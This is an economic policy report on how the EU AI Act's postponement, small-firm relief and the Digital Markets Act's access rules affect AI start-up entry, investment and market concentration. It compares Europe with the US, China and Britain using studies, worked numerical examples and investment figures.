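A software company with 249 employees could face the same choice under the AI Act. Suppose it earns €4,000 of profit per employee, and losing its small-firm relief would cost €100,000 a year. It would need 25 more employees to cover that cost, so it would do better to stay at 249 or grow well beyond 274. The French firms seem to have reasoned this way. The rules reduced only minor innovations, and firms that did innovate tended to aim for innovations large enough to help them grow far past the limit.

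The Omnibus split this jump in two by extending some of the relief to small mid-caps. A growing company now loses simplified quality management at 250 employees, and simplified documentation and the lower fine ceiling at 750. If each loss cost €50,000, the company in the example would need only 13 more employees to cover the first one. Two small jumps are easier for a growing company to manage than one large one, though its founder now has two limits to consider.

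Aghion and colleagues compare a French rule that starts at 50 employees with no rule at all. Under the AI Act, the practical alternative to relief for small firms is to apply the full duties to everyone, so the French results do not show that Europe should drop the relief. In the free-entry model used earlier, a compliance cost of 300 cut the number of firms from nine to four. An exemption for small firms would keep all nine in the market but make each of them reluctant to grow past the size limit.

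The deterrent may also be weaker in AI than in French manufacturing. The French duties apply to any company with enough employees, while most AI companies do not sell high-risk systems. An AI company can also greatly increase its sales without hiring many people, although the EU's size categories include financial limits too.

### Why uncertain firms wait

A founder who does not know what a rule will cost has a reason to wait, even if the product would be profitable on average. Suppose it costs €1 million to build a medical AI system that would bring in €1.6 million. Compliance will cost either €200,000 or €800,000, with equal probability, and the founder will find out which in a year.

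| Compliance cost | Profit if the founder builds now | Profit if the founder waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| €800,000 | −€200,000 | 0, because the founder does not build |
| Average | €100,000 | €200,000 |

Waiting is better as long as a year's delay costs less than €100,000. A large company can rely on income from its other products in the meantime, but a start-up with only one product still has to pay its staff.

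The research that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen reviewed suggests that firms often hold back in this way. In nanomedicine, for example, unclear rules slowed the development of discoveries into products. But some of the research is about quite different kinds of uncertainty, such as unpredictable monetary policy. That research is better evidence of how uncertainty affects firms in general than of what a postponed deadline will do.

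The economist Ariel Stern's work on medical devices offers a closer comparison to the AI Act. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that the first firm to introduce a new kind of device spends about a third longer in the US approval process than the firms that follow. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, estimates that such a delay costs the firm more than 7% of the revenue it can expect over the product's life. Financially constrained firms were 25% to 52% less common among the first firms than among those that followed.

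Stern attributes the longer wait to uncertainty about the regulator's requirements rather than the product's novelty. The delays fell once the FDA published objective guidance. By analogy, the first companies to take a high-risk AI system through a conformity assessment will have to work out what the Act means in practice, and later ones can copy them. Clear standards would therefore help the first companies more than later ones. If small firms avoid going first, large ones get a head start in each new use of AI.

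### Did postponing the AI Act reduce uncertainty?

The postponement removed a serious uncertainty by fixing the date when the high-risk duties start. In the first half of 2026, companies did not know whether the duties would start that August, before the standards were ready, or whether lawmakers would agree on a delay in time. The Commission's original plan for a movable start would have made the date uncertain again. A start-up that launches before December 2027 can also rely on the exemption for systems already on sale.

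Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, takes the opposite view in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The paper calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only given itself more time. A company that did not know in 2025 how much testing would satisfy an authority can now put off the question but has no better answer. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) adds that the Act's built-in experimentation and regulatory learning make it less stable in any case.

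Once lawmakers move a deadline, firms may also expect them to move it again. The EU has extended the transition periods for its medical device rules more than once. There is still little hard evidence of how delays in that system affected innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that until 2026 the claim that the delays had reduced innovation rested largely on manufacturers' self-reports.

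Both answers can be right, because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. The Omnibus made it clearer when the duties start but not what they require. The founder in the example above benefits only if the cost of compliance becomes known before the product has to comply. If guidance and standards are still missing late in 2027, founders will still face the same choice, and some will reasonably count on another delay instead of preparing.

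## What the AI Act has done so far, and how Europe compares with the US, China and Britain

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on the market. Existing studies measure how founders, investors and inventors reacted to a law they expected, usually after the Commission published its draft in April 2021. That draft differed from the final law. For example, lawmakers later added separate duties for general-purpose models.

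Some lighter duties already apply. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models. It looks for references to the Act on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, by searching 4.2 million descriptions of models and other projects, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Earlier research on the site covered only particular provisions, such as the documentation duties, so little is known about how developers are responding.

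Most companies have probably spent little on compliance so far. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners, and seven of them spent less than ten hours a month checking their projects against laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR. They expected to spend much more once the AI Act fully applies. The sample is tiny, but the answers are consistent with the Act being phased in.

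### New start-ups after April 2021

The number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the US after April 2021, according to a difference-in-differences comparison of more than 55,000 AI start-ups recorded from 2005 to 2023 in Crunchbase, a commercial database. The fall persists in checks that take the rest of the world into account. This is the most direct evidence so far that the AI Act discouraged entry, but the fall has several other possible explanations.

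One problem is late reporting. Databases often add a start-up only when it raises money, which can be years after its founding. Suppose that 1,000 AI start-ups are founded every year in both the EU and the US, and that Crunchbase eventually lists 900 of each. If after two years it lists 800 of the American ones but only 600 of the European ones, the latest figures will show 25% fewer start-ups in Europe, even though equal numbers were founded. Difference-in-differences removes a permanent gap in coverage, but not one that affects only recent years.

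Interest rates are a weaker explanation. They rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made investors less willing to fund young companies, but they rose slightly more in the United States than in the euro area. Europe may still have suffered more because it also had an energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine and depends on foreign investors for large funding rounds.

The American boom after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 is a more serious problem. If new AI start-ups rise from 100 to 110 a year in Europe and from 100 to 140 in America, Europe's number falls by 21% relative to America's, even though more people in Europe are founding companies. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) describes this general difficulty with relative measures. In the summer of 2024, the share of comparisons involving Anthropic's Claude models on Chatbot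 Arena, a site where people judge models against each other, fell from 34.6% to 16.4% because other developers had added new models. Claude's win rate barely changed once the opponents and the mix of Claude models were held constant. Ending the start-up comparison in October 2022 would avoid the boom, but would leave only 18 months of data after the Commission's draft, from the period when late reporting matters most.

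The effect is also suspiciously large. In the same records, the GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect, although far more firms had to comply with it. The draft AI Act apparently had a larger one, even though its duties were years away and it would have left most AI products almost untouched. Founders and investors may have overestimated how much the draft would cover. But if the Act were the cause, the fall should be steepest among start-ups in fields such as hiring and credit, and a total for all AI start-ups cannot show whether it was.

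### What investors thought the Act would reward

Share prices react to news within days, which avoids some of these problems. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines how listed companies' shares moved when the Commission proposed the Act. It uses an event study, which compares each share's actual return with its expected return. If a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market and the market rises by 1%, the expected gain is 1.2%. If the shares gain 1.7%, the extra half a percentage point may be a reaction to the news.

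Companies that both had a deeper presence in the EU and hired AI staff faster earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with a stable and concentrated EU presence or earlier compliance experience. Differences in size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the effect.

The paper attributes this to the companies' "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience that would help them deal with the new rules. A bank that has satisfied European supervisors for years already has people who can document a model and answer an inspector's questions. A competitor from outside would have to hire and train such people, so the Act would raise its costs more than the bank's.

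A company can even gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In the earlier example of two competing firms, suppose a new rule adds 2 to the large firm's unit cost and 6 to the small firm's, because only the large firm has dealt with similar rules before.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost, experienced firm | 25 | 27 |
| Unit cost, inexperienced firm | 40 | 46 |
| Sales, experienced firm | 30 | 30.7 |
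| Sales, inexperienced firm | 15 | 11.7 |
| Price | 55 | 57.7 |
| Profit, experienced firm | 900 | 940 |
| HHI | 5,556 | about 6,000 |

The experienced firm gains whenever the rule costs its rival more than twice as much per unit. Consistent with this, the paper reports that companies with a strong EU presence and growing AI staff later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less of a presence there. This supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because a company's EU share can also rise when its sales elsewhere fall.

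The study would give the same result if all AI companies lost value and the experienced ones lost less, so higher returns do not show that investors welcomed the Act. Investors were also judging the 2021 draft of the Act.

The study does not directly measure effects on start-ups, because start-ups have no listed shares. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues faced the same limit in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, which examines Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The ban had no significant effect on the total value of Italian listed companies. They suggest that listed companies, which tend to be large, may have gained slightly at the expense of smaller private rivals, because the ban held back innovation that threatens incumbents. Gains among listed companies after the AI Act proposal could likewise include business that investors expected unlisted firms to lose.

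A young Berlin company is in the EU but has no compliance record, so it might be as badly placed as a newcomer from Texas. Microsoft, by contrast, has sold to European banks and governments for decades. The result supports the argument that rules protect established firms, but gives little support to the argument that they protect European ones. It also suggests that the postponement helps inexperienced firms by giving them another sixteen months to learn.

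### AI medical devices

Medicine is a good place to look for early harm from the AI Act, because many medical AI systems fall under its high-risk duties. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compared six years of data from before and after the Act's announcement, covering approvals of AI medical devices, new patent filings and venture capital for AI health companies. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in any source except data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Averages for EU and non-EU countries differed in the OECD data, but this comparison was only descriptive.

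This result counts against the claim that announcing the Act quickly drove medical AI out of Europe. It is weaker evidence about the Act's eventual effect, because a device that reached patients in 2023 was usually in development well before 2021, and its maker had little reason to abandon it over duties that were still years away. Medical devices also already had to pass strict European checks, so the Act adds to an existing burden. Makers of AI hiring tools could react differently because their products had faced no comparable check.

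A real effect can also fail to reach statistical significance. If the number of approved devices normally varies between 20 and 40 a quarter, a fall of 10% would be very hard to detect. More data does not always help. Bertamini and colleagues studied a link between AI hiring and employment across 24 to 27 European countries, and found that most of the signal came from two or three of them. The effect would have had to be 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as their estimate for them to detect it reliably. This problem is severe in studies of the AI Act. The law covers all 27 member states at once, so however many companies a study includes, it is largely comparing one bloc with a few other economies.

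### Patents and research spending

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. It compares the number of applications to the European Patent Office for core AI methods, such as neural networks, in 2021 with the average for 2016 to 2020.

| | All AI patent applications | Applications involving several countries |
|---|---|---|
| EU | +97.9% | +126.7% |
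| United States | +78.6% | +104.9% |
| Rest of the world | +102.3% | Not reported |

Patents that involve several countries tend to be more valuable, so the second column suggests that Europe's growth did not come from trivial ones. But 2021 is the only year in the data that includes any time after the proposal, and almost a third of it had passed before the Commission published the draft. Most of the research behind that year's applications was done even earlier.

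Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of American, British, South Korean and Swiss data that matched the EU's record before 2021. The EU's figure for AI patents then rose 3.8 percentage points above the mix's. To see how unusual this was, they repeated the calculation for 11 other economies as if each had proposed the Act. The EU came seventh out of 12, so the gap could easily have arisen by chance.

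Subsidies are another problem, because the EU was also introducing a €43 billion programme for chips and putting about €15.3 billion into research on digital and industrial technology. Regulation and this spending rose so closely together that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects, so they describe the result as the effect of the whole package. They consider the GDPR a cleaner test because it came without matching subsidies. After it started to apply, EU patents for privacy technology grew 25 percentage points less than American ones, although the EU did better among patents involving several countries.

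They also argue that inventors responded to years of EU policy announcements. A running count of 17 official documents on AI matches the growth in patents much better than a marker for the Act. But such a count can only go up, and AI patents rose steeply everywhere in the same years as the technology improved. Tomić and Dragičević checked for this by adding the dates of two technical breakthroughs, which made no significant difference, but a single date cannot capture a boom that builds over a decade.

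Even patent data covering more years would not settle how the Act affects competition, because the number of patents can rise while the number of competitors falls. This would happen if one industrial company filed 200 more AI patents while ten start-ups closed without having filed any.

### Does regulation explain only 2% of the gap?

In political debate, people are most likely to cite this study's figure on research spending. The EU spends a smaller share of its GDP on research than the United States does, and the gap grew from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023. Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries to estimate how much of this gap six factors explain.

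The method estimates how much research spending changes with a factor across countries, then multiplies that by the difference in the factor between the EU and the United States. For example, if countries with ten percentage points more high-tech industry spend an extra 0.4% of GDP on research, and the United States has ten points more than the EU, high-tech industry would account for 0.4 points of the spending gap. If the whole gap were 1.2 points, that would be a third of it.

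| Factor | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Less high-tech industry | 48% |
| Lower public research spending | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Less integrated markets | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. The estimate for regulation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%, but even the upper end is small.

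The AI Act cannot account for any of that 1.7%, because the data end in 2023 and the Act became law in 2024. The study measures regulation with the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers whole economies. The index does not measure the GDPR or rules on AI, so a country could abolish all its AI rules without changing its score much.

Research spending is also an imperfect measure of how many firms enter the market. A start-up that builds a CV-sorting tool on someone else's model may do hardly any formal research, so a country could lose every such firm with no visible change in its research spending. The estimate supports the view that general regulation explains little of Europe's lag in research, but it doesn't measure how many AI firms Europe has lost because of its digital rules.

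### Investment and the number of AI firms

The newest international figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), and cover private investment such as venture capital.

| | Private AI investment in 2025 | Total, 2013–2025 | Newly funded AI companies in 2025 | Newly funded companies per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
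| United States | $285.9bn | $757.3bn | 1,953 | 5.7 |
| China | $12.4bn | $131.8bn | 161 | 0.1 |
| Britain | $5.9bn | $34.1bn | 172 | 2.5 |
| France | $4.4bn | $15.6bn | 84 | 1.2 |
| Germany | $3.9bn | $17.2bn | 92 | 1.1 |

The last column divides the number of companies by approximate population. Europe as a whole, apparently including Britain, received $20.9 billion in 2025. OpenAI raised nearly twice as much in a single round that year.

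*Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (Our World in Data, 2026) identifies AI companies through keyword searches of their descriptions and websites, and counts only those that have raised more than $1.5 million. This leaves out companies that live off their first customers and many that raise smaller amounts. Small funding rounds are probably more common in Warsaw than in San Francisco. The count can also include companies that aren't new, because an existing firm can enter the data by adding "AI" to its website without changing its product.

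In 2025, AI investment rose by 160.2% in the United States and by 7.2% in Europe. European investment therefore fell from about 18% of the American amount to about 7%, even though it grew in absolute terms. Most of that change comes from a few very large American deals, so attributing it to European rules would be a serious mistake.

Such deals account for most of the value of AI investment worldwide. Bertamini and colleagues cite an estimate that mega-deals, usually defined as rounds of at least $100 million, make up about 73% of it. In 2025, 28 of 5,505 funding rounds exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 the year before, while 81% were below $50 million. The number of newly funded AI companies also rose by 71% that year.

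A single country can distort European totals in the same way. Infrastructure seemed to receive 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but Bertamini and colleagues found that investors from one country accounted for most of that. Among investors from EU member states, infrastructure's share was 28%.

Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, instead counted established companies, finding 1,246 worldwide that are worth more than $500 million and produce AI or the chips, cloud services and data tools behind it. Nearly 700 are American and about 250 Chinese. The euro area has 59, Israel 42 and Britain 40. Most of the value of the euro area's firms is in applications, where the AI Act's high-risk duties mainly fall. Europe therefore has more to lose from badly designed duties than its small share of the world's AI firms suggests.

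### Capital and companies that leave

Europe's shortage of AI investment is mostly a shortage of venture capital in general. Between 2020 and 2025, the United States had €1.33 trillion of venture capital and put 34% of it into AI, while Europe had €252 billion and put in 18%, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). The United States therefore invested about €452 billion in AI, ten times Europe's €45 billion. If Europe had also put 34% into AI, it would have invested €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American amount.

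The AI Act should mainly affect the share of Europe's venture capital that goes into AI, and only indirectly the total. It could therefore explain at most the smaller part of the gap. Even that part has other causes, including the very large sums that American investors put into a few model developers. The GDPR and other digital rules might also have reduced the total, since they affect many kinds of technology company.

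Companies that need large sums feel the shortage most. EU investors supply most of the money in early rounds of less than €10 million, but their participation falls to 26% in AI deals above €25 million. Most late-stage money comes from the United States and Britain, which makes European start-ups sensitive to how foreign investors view the EU's rules. Jin and colleagues found that some American investors became more cautious after the GDPR. Europe's large, established companies could fill part of the gap, but they provide only 15% of the venture capital for AI in the EU, compared with 25% across all fields.

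Rishabh and Shreeti found that economies with more venture capital relative to their size have more AI firms. A score ten points higher on a 100-point scale of venture capital activity is associated with about 39% more firms, and extra bank lending worth 10% of GDP with only about 5% more, though the two scales are not directly comparable. The link with venture capital is plausible because banks want collateral and steady income, which young AI firms often lack. But investors also go where good companies already are, and a comparison of countries at one time cannot show which came first.

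A shortage of capital can also make companies leave. About 30% of the unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion) that Europe produced between 2008 and 2021 moved abroad, mostly to the United States, according to The Next Web's opinion article *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*. The article says they left for capital, customers and a bigger market, not to escape the GDPR. It gives no evidence of their motives, but the dates rule out the AI Act as a cause of nearly all these moves.

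A company that leaves does not necessarily stop competing in Europe. If a Stockholm AI software firm moves its headquarters to New York and keeps its European customers, concentration in Europe stays the same, though Europe loses tax revenue, jobs and perhaps some control over its technology. The move also widens the gap between Sweden and the United States in statistics on AI firms, even though the number of suppliers in Europe has not changed.

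Data on inventors are no better at measuring who leaves. Tomić and Dragičević found that from 2018 to 2022, European companies filed 22 to 47 more AI patents a year based on work by people living in America than American companies filed based on work by people living in Europe. They take this as evidence against a brain drain. But patent records give an inventor's current country of residence, so a French researcher who moves to San Francisco to work for an American company appears as an American inventor. The method therefore misses the people politicians worry about. America may also be attracting fewer researchers. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017.

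### China: strict rules and strong firms

Opponents of deregulation often point to China, where developers have nearly caught up with American ones despite strict and frequently changing rules. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI. Bruegel adds that China severely limits the flow of data across its borders.

State money confounds the comparison because it can help companies pay for compliance. Chinese government funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which the private investment figures leave out. Adding it to China's private total since 2013 gives about $316 billion. The American private total is 5.7 times China's private total and about 2.4 times the combined figure, although the periods differ. In March 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced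 technologies.

Chinese developers also have a huge, protected home market, while Mistral has to follow Europe's rules and compete with ChatGPT for European customers.

Compliance costs also depend on what the rules cover. China's rules on chatbots are mostly about political control of content, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties concern the safety and fairness of particular uses. A Chinese company that makes software for reading X-rays may be barely affected by the rules on political speech, so its compliance costs could be lower than a European competitor's even though China's rules are stricter overall.

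China is also a much better example of strong firms than of easy entry. It had 161 newly funded AI companies in 2025, fewer than Britain, whose population is about a twentieth the size. This figure gives some support to the view that strict rules favour large companies, but it comes from a database that relies on company descriptions and private funding and may miss many Chinese start-ups. Using official registrations, Cai and colleagues estimated that generative AI brought about 51,000 additional Chinese firms every quarter. Estimates of entry in China therefore depend heavily on which count one uses.

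### The United States: many start-ups and a few dominant firms

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, and it has both more new AI companies and larger AI companies than anywhere else. Supporters of lighter rules can point to its 1,953 newly funded companies, and critics to the small number of firms that lead in models and cloud computing. These facts concern different layers of the AI supply chain, and together they suggest that light rules prevent neither entry into applications nor concentration in models.

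It does not show that light rules caused either outcome. American founders also have far more venture capital, a single large market and universities that have trained much of the world's AI talent. AI investment varies widely between states, although federal law is the same everywhere. The Next Web (2026) reports that California received $218 billion in 2025, more than three quarters of the US total, and California regulates AI more actively than most states do. Investors evidently care more about being near Silicon Valley's companies and engineers than about avoiding California's laws, at least at the present level of regulation.

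American rules are not always light. State governments have started issuing their own AI rules, and companies also follow signals from the Federal Trade Commission, as Jones notes. The federal government can also intervene abruptly, as it did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend all public access to its new Fable model, including inside the United States, according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*. The controls formally applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to cut everyone off to be sure it complied.

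A European start-up that had built its product on Fable would have lost access even if it had done nothing wrong and European law had not changed. The rules of the country that supplies the model can matter as much to application firms as the rules at home. GlobalCapital concludes that Europe needs better capital markets so that its technology companies can compete.

### Britain: next door but outside the AI Act

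Comparing Britain with its EU neighbours is the closest thing to a test of the AI Act's effects. Britain left the EU in 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act, and has not passed a similar law. It is similar to France and Germany in size, income and scientific strength. It also kept a version of the GDPR, so the AI Act is one of the clearer differences between its digital regulation and that of its neighbours.

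Relative to population, Britain has about twice as many newly funded AI companies as France or Germany, and more than three times as many AI firms worth over $500 million as the euro area. This lead predates the AI Act. London has long had Europe's largest pool of venture capital, and British founders work in English, which makes it easier to sell to American customers and hire from abroad.

Changes over time are therefore more informative than levels, and they do not favour Britain. From 2013 to 2024, Britain received 15% more private AI investment than France and Germany combined. In 2025, the first year in which parts of the AI Act applied, it received 28% less than they did. AI patent applications also grew more slowly in Britain (51%) than in the EU (87%), according to a separate comparison by Tomić and Dragičević.

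If avoiding the AI Act gave a country a large and immediate advantage, Britain should have gained ground, but one year of investment data is weak evidence. Mistral's €1.7 billion round in September 2025 made up close to half of France's total for the year, and without it Britain would have been only slightly behind France. Leaving the EU also made it harder for British companies to hire Europeans and sell in the single market, and for several years it shut British researchers out of much EU funding. These losses could hide a benefit from lighter AI rules.

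A British company that sells a hiring tool to a German employer must meet the same high-risk duties under the AI Act as a company in Munich. British companies avoid these duties only if they don't sell in the EU. Britain's experience can therefore help us judge what happens when founders can start companies under lighter rules, but not what would happen if those rules applied across the whole European market.

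British start-ups have had lighter AI rules than their neighbours but still raise less than half as much capital as American ones, relative to the size of the economy. Start-ups in Britain and Ireland, the best-funded region in Europe, raise about 0.35% of GDP, compared with 0.74% in the United States, according to figures in The Next Web's article.

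## What happens when rules that restrain dominant firms are applied or relaxed

While lawmakers were postponing parts of the AI Act in 2026, the European Commission tightened its restraints on dominant firms in AI. Between June and December it ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp, told Google to open Android and its search data to competitors, and brought Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). A few very large companies pay for these measures, so the argument about fixed compliance costs for small firms hardly applies. The dispute is over whether giving rivals access brings in competitors or discourages investment in new products.

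### How access rules are meant to work

A company can build a better AI assistant than Google's and still fail if Android phones respond only to "Hey Google". Most people carry one phone, so whoever owns its operating system controls how other companies reach them. Bruegel (2026) argues that rival AI services therefore need a legal right to the same access that the owner's services have.

| What rivals need | How a dominant firm can hold them back | What a market-opening rule can require |
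|---|---|---|
| Phone features | Reserve them for its own assistant | Equal access |
| Messaging services | Ban rival chatbots or charge them | Access on fair terms |
| Search data | Keep the data to itself | Sharing in anonymised form |
| Cloud computing | Make it expensive to leave | Easier switching and data transfer |
| Independent distributors | Buy them | Merger review, with conditions or a ban |

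The DMA supports such access by banning platforms from favouring their own services in rankings. Access helps a rival little if the platform then hides the rival's product.

The DMA sets these duties in advance. Ordinary antitrust law applies to any dominant company, but authorities must prove an abuse in each case, and a remedy can take a decade, according to Bruegel. Merger control works earlier, by preventing a company from gaining power through a purchase.

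### Early intervention or patience

Supporters of early action fear that competition in an AI market will be lost before an ordinary antitrust case ends. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to update the DMA regularly, especially for AI. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, replies that AI is already competitive and that early intervention would deter investment. Several industry studies reach the same conclusions. In their report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, discussed earlier, Meyers and Bourreau took a middle position. They would give challengers time to compete but worried about switching costs.

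In principle, requiring Google to share Android features with competing AI assistants can discourage it from investing in new ones. Suppose a feature costs €100 million to develop and would earn Google €150 million if only its own assistant, Gemini, could use it, but €80 million if every assistant could. Google would not build the feature if it had to share it. The same requirement could encourage other companies to invest in assistants that use Android's existing features, so the effect on total investment depends on which response is larger. Nobody seems to have measured either response for AI.

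### What happened to browsers, maps and banks

Since March 2024, the DMA has required gatekeepers to show phone users a screen for choosing a browser. Makers of alternative browsers have reported a surge in use, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first formal assessment of the DMA. Aloha, a small browser company in Cyprus, told Reuters that its number of users in the EU rose 250% in the first month.

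Such percentages are a poor measure of concentration. If a browser with 0.2% of the market grows by 250%, it reaches 0.7%. If all its new users come from a leader with 80%, the leader falls to 79.5% and the HHI drops by about 79 points, or roughly 1%. The gain could still decide whether the small company survives. The figures also come from companies that benefit from the rule, and companies that gained nothing have little reason to publicise it.

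Google also removed the direct links to Google Maps from its search results to comply with the DMA, but this had an even weaker effect. Pape and Rossi (2024), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, found that more Europeans then took the extra step of searching for Google Maps by name, with no clear shift to competing map services.

Open banking offers better evidence of entry. Under open banking rules, a bank must pass a customer's transaction data to another company if the customer asks. A new lender can then check a bakery's income before offering it a loan, which previously only the bakery's own bank could do. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) found that 49 countries had adopted some form of open banking, and that venture capital investment in financial start-ups rose after adoption. In British data, small businesses that shared their records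 formed new relationships with lenders other than traditional banks.

Governments may have adopted open banking where they already expected financial start-ups to grow, and more investment does not prove that large banks lost market share. In a model that Babina and colleagues fitted to the data, open banking may also raise the price of credit for customers who keep their records private, because lenders treat the refusal to share as a bad sign.

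Open banking differs from the browser and maps cases because it gave start-ups something they needed to make a product at all, whereas a choice screen helps only if people want to switch. Access to Android features and search data is closer to open banking in this respect, so it might affect entry more than the browser screens did.

### Products that arrived late in Europe

Gatekeepers have delayed several products in the EU and blamed the DMA. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until that December. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back three things from the EU: its Apple Intelligence features, a feature that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and a screen-sharing tool. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Apple also delayed live translation through its AirPods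 in 2025.

These delays harm users, but it is uncertain how far the DMA caused them. A company may release a product late because complying with the law is expensive, because it wants to put pressure on lawmakers, or because the product is not ready in other languages. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would restrict competition. Relaxing the DMA would not have prevented the delays caused by data protection law, including those of the AI models that Martens described. The five-month absence of Threads, like the delays to the AI models, also temporarily protected smaller competitors in Europe from a powerful rival.

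### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

A dominant company may shut out rivals when it thinks no rule prevents it, as Meta did with chatbots on WhatsApp. Until October 2025, companies such as OpenAI could offer their assistants through WhatsApp's business interface without paying for access. On 15 October Meta introduced a ban on general-purpose assistants other than its own, Meta AI. After the Commission objected, Meta readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee.

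The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains why it ordered Meta on 9 June to restore the old terms. The Commission thought that Meta probably held a dominant position and was abusing it, and that the fee in practice had the same effect as the ban. It issued the order under antitrust law rather than the DMA. The order was only the second of its kind under the present procedure, after one against the chip company Broadcom in 2019.

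A fee can work like a ban because chatbots send so many messages. If Meta charged €0.03 per reply and a user received 300 replies a month from a rival chatbot, the chatbot's owner would owe Meta €9 a month for that user, who may be paying the owner nothing. For Meta AI, the same fee would only move money within Meta.

Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's complaint that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The objection has some force, because OpenAI can reach customers without WhatsApp. A small European assistant probably needs the access more, but the order gives both the same right. More competition between large companies would still lower concentration, even if no start-up benefited.

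MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision, published in October, also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Teresa Ribera, the current competition commissioner, said when she announced the order that she hoped to decide the case sooner (Ribera, 2026). Neither the Commission nor Meta has published figures on how many users rival assistants lost during the ban, which would be the best measure of the rule's value.

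### Android's features

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted two binding decisions that spell out what Google must do under the DMA. One concerns Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have on their phones.

According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services, Google must open 11 Android features to other AI services free of charge. A user will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, let it see what is on the screen, and have it order food by operating a delivery app in the background. Google must also give rivals equal use of the small AI models that come with the phone. If Google improves one of these features for Gemini, it must offer the improvement to competitors at the same time.

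The deadline for most of this is 1 August 2027, but Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Two years is a long time in a market where the leading model has changed every few months, and many users may have settled on Gemini by then.

For five sensitive features, including screen automation, Google may admit only services that meet privacy and security standards. Independent bodies will help certify them, and each assessment must end within four weeks. Such checks are reasonable because an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons could also empty a bank account. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on a law blog, criticises the arrangement for returning some discretion to Google that the Commission's April draft had removed. A rejected start-up might win a dispute after a year but lose its customers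 in the meantime.

### Google's search data

The other decision requires Google to share data on what people search for, which results they see and which they click. This data helps a search engine work out what a vague query means and which pages answer it. Google has held more than 90% of the European search market for decades, so no rival can collect nearly as much.

Google had already offered to share search data under the Digital Markets Act, but the offer excluded AI chatbots and left out between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. Hardly anyone took it up. Chatbots that search the web now also qualify for the data, which they may use to improve their search but not to train general-purpose models.

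Stronger privacy protection makes the data less useful to competitors, so the Commission had to choose a compromise. Google must delete very long queries and those with rare terms, such as names and street addresses, and place every user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Rivals already see common searches such as "weather Paris" often enough. They probably need the most help with unusual searches, which are also the most likely to identify someone.

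The decision also limits which companies can get the data. A search company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. A company founded three years ago that entered the European market last year would not qualify, however much money it had raised. Applicants must pass an independent audit before they receive any data and at least once a year afterwards.

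The price covers Google's extra costs and a limited return on capital. Part of the price is fixed, because recipients share the cost of setting up the system. If that cost were €12 million and they split it equally, four recipients would pay €3 million each, while 40 would pay €300,000 each. Access rules can therefore add a fixed cost, and a very small search engine may find both the audit and the price too expensive.

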